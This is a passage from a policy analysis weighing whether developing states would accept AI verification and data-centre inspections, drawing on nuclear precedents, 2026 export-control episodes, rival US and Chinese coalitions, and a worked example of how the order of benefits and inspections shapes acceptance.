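The nuclear record only partly supports the forecast that states would refuse AI verification until benefits arrive, since most states that complained about slow disarmament still accepted the Additional Protocol. But diplomats who remember the NPT's extension in 1995 would have good reason to ask for the benefits first, and several of the same countries would take part in any talks on AI.

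American export policy is a more recent reason for caution. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. An official said the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Foreign customers had done nothing to cause this, but they lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it entirely.

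Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the episode undermined the government's own programme for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A foreign government could draw a similar conclusion about benefit-sharing. If Washington can withdraw a product from paying customers overnight, it could presumably withdraw a subsidised one from a country that had already admitted inspectors.

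Sovereignty is another obstacle to AI verification. BRICS leaders want each country to write its own AI rules and apply its own security policies. The South Centre wants governments to treat national training data as a sovereign resource. Inspectors at a data centre might also see tax files, hospital records and bank accounts, which they would not find at a uranium plant. Remote checks limited to chips would reduce this problem if officials trusted them.

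### Reasons to expect acceptance

A state that imports all its advanced chips takes a risk by refusing verification. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026), an account of a meeting at Duke University, describes how countries that rely on other people's infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access. Participants suggested pooling computing power across countries, which might let several governments hold out together. Those governments would first have to agree on who pays and who gets priority when computing power is short, and they would still need to buy the chips.

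Governments also fear being left out. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 without first insisting on free computing power. It said that membership would secure access to key technologies (Ahmad, 2026, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains*).

Countries without frontier AI are still exposed to its harms. Fraudsters can use a foreign model against people in Lagos as easily as in London. BRICS leaders named fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation as misuses to prevent, and the Group of 77 is worried about surveillance. In the earlier model, a state that expects verification to reduce such harms has a larger s, the direct benefit of accepting. But inspecting big data centres would do little about fake videos made on a home computer. It would help more with the danger from very large training runs, which seems more remote to many governments.

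Rival offers could also persuade states to sign up early. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Brazil and ten African countries among them. At least seven more, including Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). DW reports that President Xi promised fair access to AI training and support for developing countries. Washington's rival offer is Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June summit and has a fund expected to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each.

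A country can join both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kazakhstan is a partner in the first and, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a founder of the second. Competition between Washington and Beijing may therefore bring benefits before anyone has to bargain over inspections. It also lets a state that dislikes one side's terms turn to the other, as Egypt did when it bought Russian reactors. If Washington and Beijing backed the same verification scheme, a state that refused it would lose much of that advantage.

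### Whether developing countries would refuse together

Cai and Guan forecast that the Global South will not become an organised "third pole" in AI governance in the near term, for three reasons. Its members' capabilities differ too much. The UAE builds giant data centres, while some island states still lack basic infrastructure. Members also depend on different suppliers, some on American cloud services and others on Chinese infrastructure and open models. Finally, they want different things from AI rules, ranging from help with public services to technological independence.

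Cai and Guan instead expect loose coordination on single issues, such as cheaper computing power, open models and data in local languages. Governments would raise each issue wherever they expected the best hearing, perhaps computing power at the G20 and ethics at UNESCO. They admit that most of this coordination has so far produced declarations and working groups rather than money or joint purchasing. Their forecast is an informed judgement, based on about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies. Cai and Guan also work in China, whose government is building an organisation that many of these countries have joined.

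Their forecast fits the nuclear record fairly well. The issues on their list are requests, which states can easily make together. In a joint refusal, each member would have to give something up and would be tempted to take a separate deal, as countries did when they kept sending influenza samples while Indonesia held out.

The Non-Aligned Movement's example suggests a more likely pattern, though this too is a forecast. Developing countries could agree that verification must be voluntary and come with support, while letting each government decide whether to accept it. Countries that host data centres would then bargain separately over what inspectors may see, and most of the others would sign if signing required little of them.

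### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Horowitz and Kahn reject nuclear nonproliferation as a model for AI. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they point to three differences:

- AI has far more uses. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while almost any business or ministry might use AI.
- Nobody can control an ingredient of AI as suppliers control enriched uranium and plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese firms may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the number that developers need.
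- Even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, so the second-best system is still worth having.

They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. For AI, they prefer standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Their point about ingredients is the most important one here, but it depends on timing. They accept that a few firms dominate advanced chip production but call this dominance temporary. Belfield expected it to last for years if not decades. If both are right, the threat to withhold chips is strong now but will weaken. A state that expects this could do better by waiting, and the supplier should want to settle soon.

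Horowitz and Kahn also insist that AI is not a weapon, and in 2025 they were unsure whether it would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. A year later the US government was restricting models on security grounds. Those restrictions don't show that the nuclear model fits AI, since a government can find a technology dangerous without being able to contain it.

Brazil asked the nuclear-weapon states for progress towards giving up their arsenals, whereas developing countries are asking for computing power, money and training, which suppliers can deliver in portions without giving up their lead. This concession is much smaller relative to what the refusing state offers, so a Gulf state might well win something by refusing to admit inspectors, as Indonesia did by refusing to send samples.

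### Conditions without a treaty

Chip suppliers can often get what they want without asking a government to sign a treaty. The UAE's experience shows how:

- From October 2023, American exporters needed licences to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East. A later rule let data centres apply for approval to receive chips without a licence for each supplier, according to Freifeld, in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*.
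- During the Biden administration the Emirati company G42 promised to cut its ties with the Chinese company Huawei, which helped it win a partnership with Microsoft. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) adds that officials capped chip sales to many countries, but let firms exceed the caps if they made security commitments.
- The Trump administration dropped the caps and made a separate deal, under which the two countries match each other's investments and American operators run the data centres.
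- In early summer 2026 the promised chips were still held up by disputes within the administration, and Emirati leaders were growing frustrated, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).
- In July the United States improved the UAE's export status but limited advanced chips to approved entities, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

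The UAE had no vote on these rules and could decline them only by going without the chips, so p, the penalty for refusing, was large from the start. When the chips were late, it complained but kept cooperating. This is some evidence that even a rich host of data centres would accept a supplier's terms before all the benefits arrived.

However, the terms had little to do with making AI safe. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) justified the July upgrade by citing Emirati support for US national security interests, including a military operation. The US government could fairly easily add a safety inspection to the next licence. But the inspectors would report to Washington, and other countries would have to take its word for what they found. The licence would also bind only the buyer and not the seller, which is the inequality that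 developing countries complain about most.

### What open models do to the threat

A supplier can also threaten to cut off access to AI systems, but the threat is weak if a good substitute is free. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice many countries face between proprietary American systems and Chinese models with openly released weights. During the dispute over Fable 5, CEPA, a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese systems would probably match that model within months and pointed out that American export controls could not cover them.

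A state that refuses verification loses the difference in value between the system it is denied and the best one it can still get. Suppose (with invented figures) that a frontier system is worth 10 to a country's health ministry and an open one is worth 9. Without the frontier system, the ministry loses only 1. For the agency that defends the country's networks, the figures might be 10 and 4, because attackers may be using the newest systems. That agency loses 6, so the threat of being denied the frontier system would worry it much more than it would worry the ministry.

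For the same reason, access to a slightly better model is a poor reward for accepting inspectors. A government still needs computers to run an open model, so it is more likely to bargain over chips and computing time.

Open models could also become less useful as a substitute. Developers may stop publishing new weights, and governments relying on older models would then gradually fall behind. Washington and Beijing might even agree to restrict open releases if both came to see them as dangerous, though there is no sign yet of such an agreement.

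### Computing power in three instalments

Whether a state accepts a bargain can depend on which part is delivered first, even when both sides would gain from it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single roadmap for frontier model testing and access to infrastructure, but governments would still have to decide which comes first.

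In a hypothetical deal, a group of chip-producing countries offers computing power to a mid-sized state with a few large data centres. The state would receive three yearly instalments in return for three years of inspection rights. Each instalment is worth 4 to the state, and in each year of inspection it loses the equivalent of 3 through expense, intrusion and exposed secrets. If everyone delivers, the state gains 12, loses 9 and ends up 3 ahead. But it thinks each instalment has only an 80% chance of arriving, and it expects no more if one fails to arrive.

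| Order of delivery | Expected result for the state | Most it could lose | Chance per instalment it needs to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grants all three years of inspection at the start and cannot withdraw | 4 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) − 9 = −1.19 | 9 | About 86% |
| Each year it admits inspectors first, and stops if no instalment follows | 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128 = 0.49 | 3 | 75% |
| Each year the instalment comes first, then the inspectors | 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 | 0 | Anything above zero |

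In the second row, the first year is worth 0.8 × 4 − 3 = 0.2. The later years are worth less because the deal may already have ended.

The state refuses the first offer and accepts the other two, although the computing power, the inspections and its trust in the suppliers are the same in all three. An observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that the state opposes inspection, when it objects to going first.

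The result for the second offer assumes that inspection does the state equal harm each year, but inspectors may learn most of a site's secrets on their first visits. If the state loses 5 in the first year and 2 in each later year, the total loss is still 9, but the expected result falls to −0.07 and the state narrowly refuses.

The third offer also carries a risk for suppliers. Once the last instalment has arrived, the state could save 3 by shutting the inspectors out. Rented computing time would protect suppliers better than shipped chips because they could cut it off, but for the same reason the state would probably rather own the chips.

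The state's alternatives can matter more than the order of inspections and benefits. If a rival power offered computing power worth 2.5 without inspections, the state would prefer that to any of the three offers. If there were no rival and the suppliers threatened to cut off existing chip sales worth 2, refusing would leave the state at −2. It would then accept even the first offer, worth −1.19, and would have good reason to look for another supplier.
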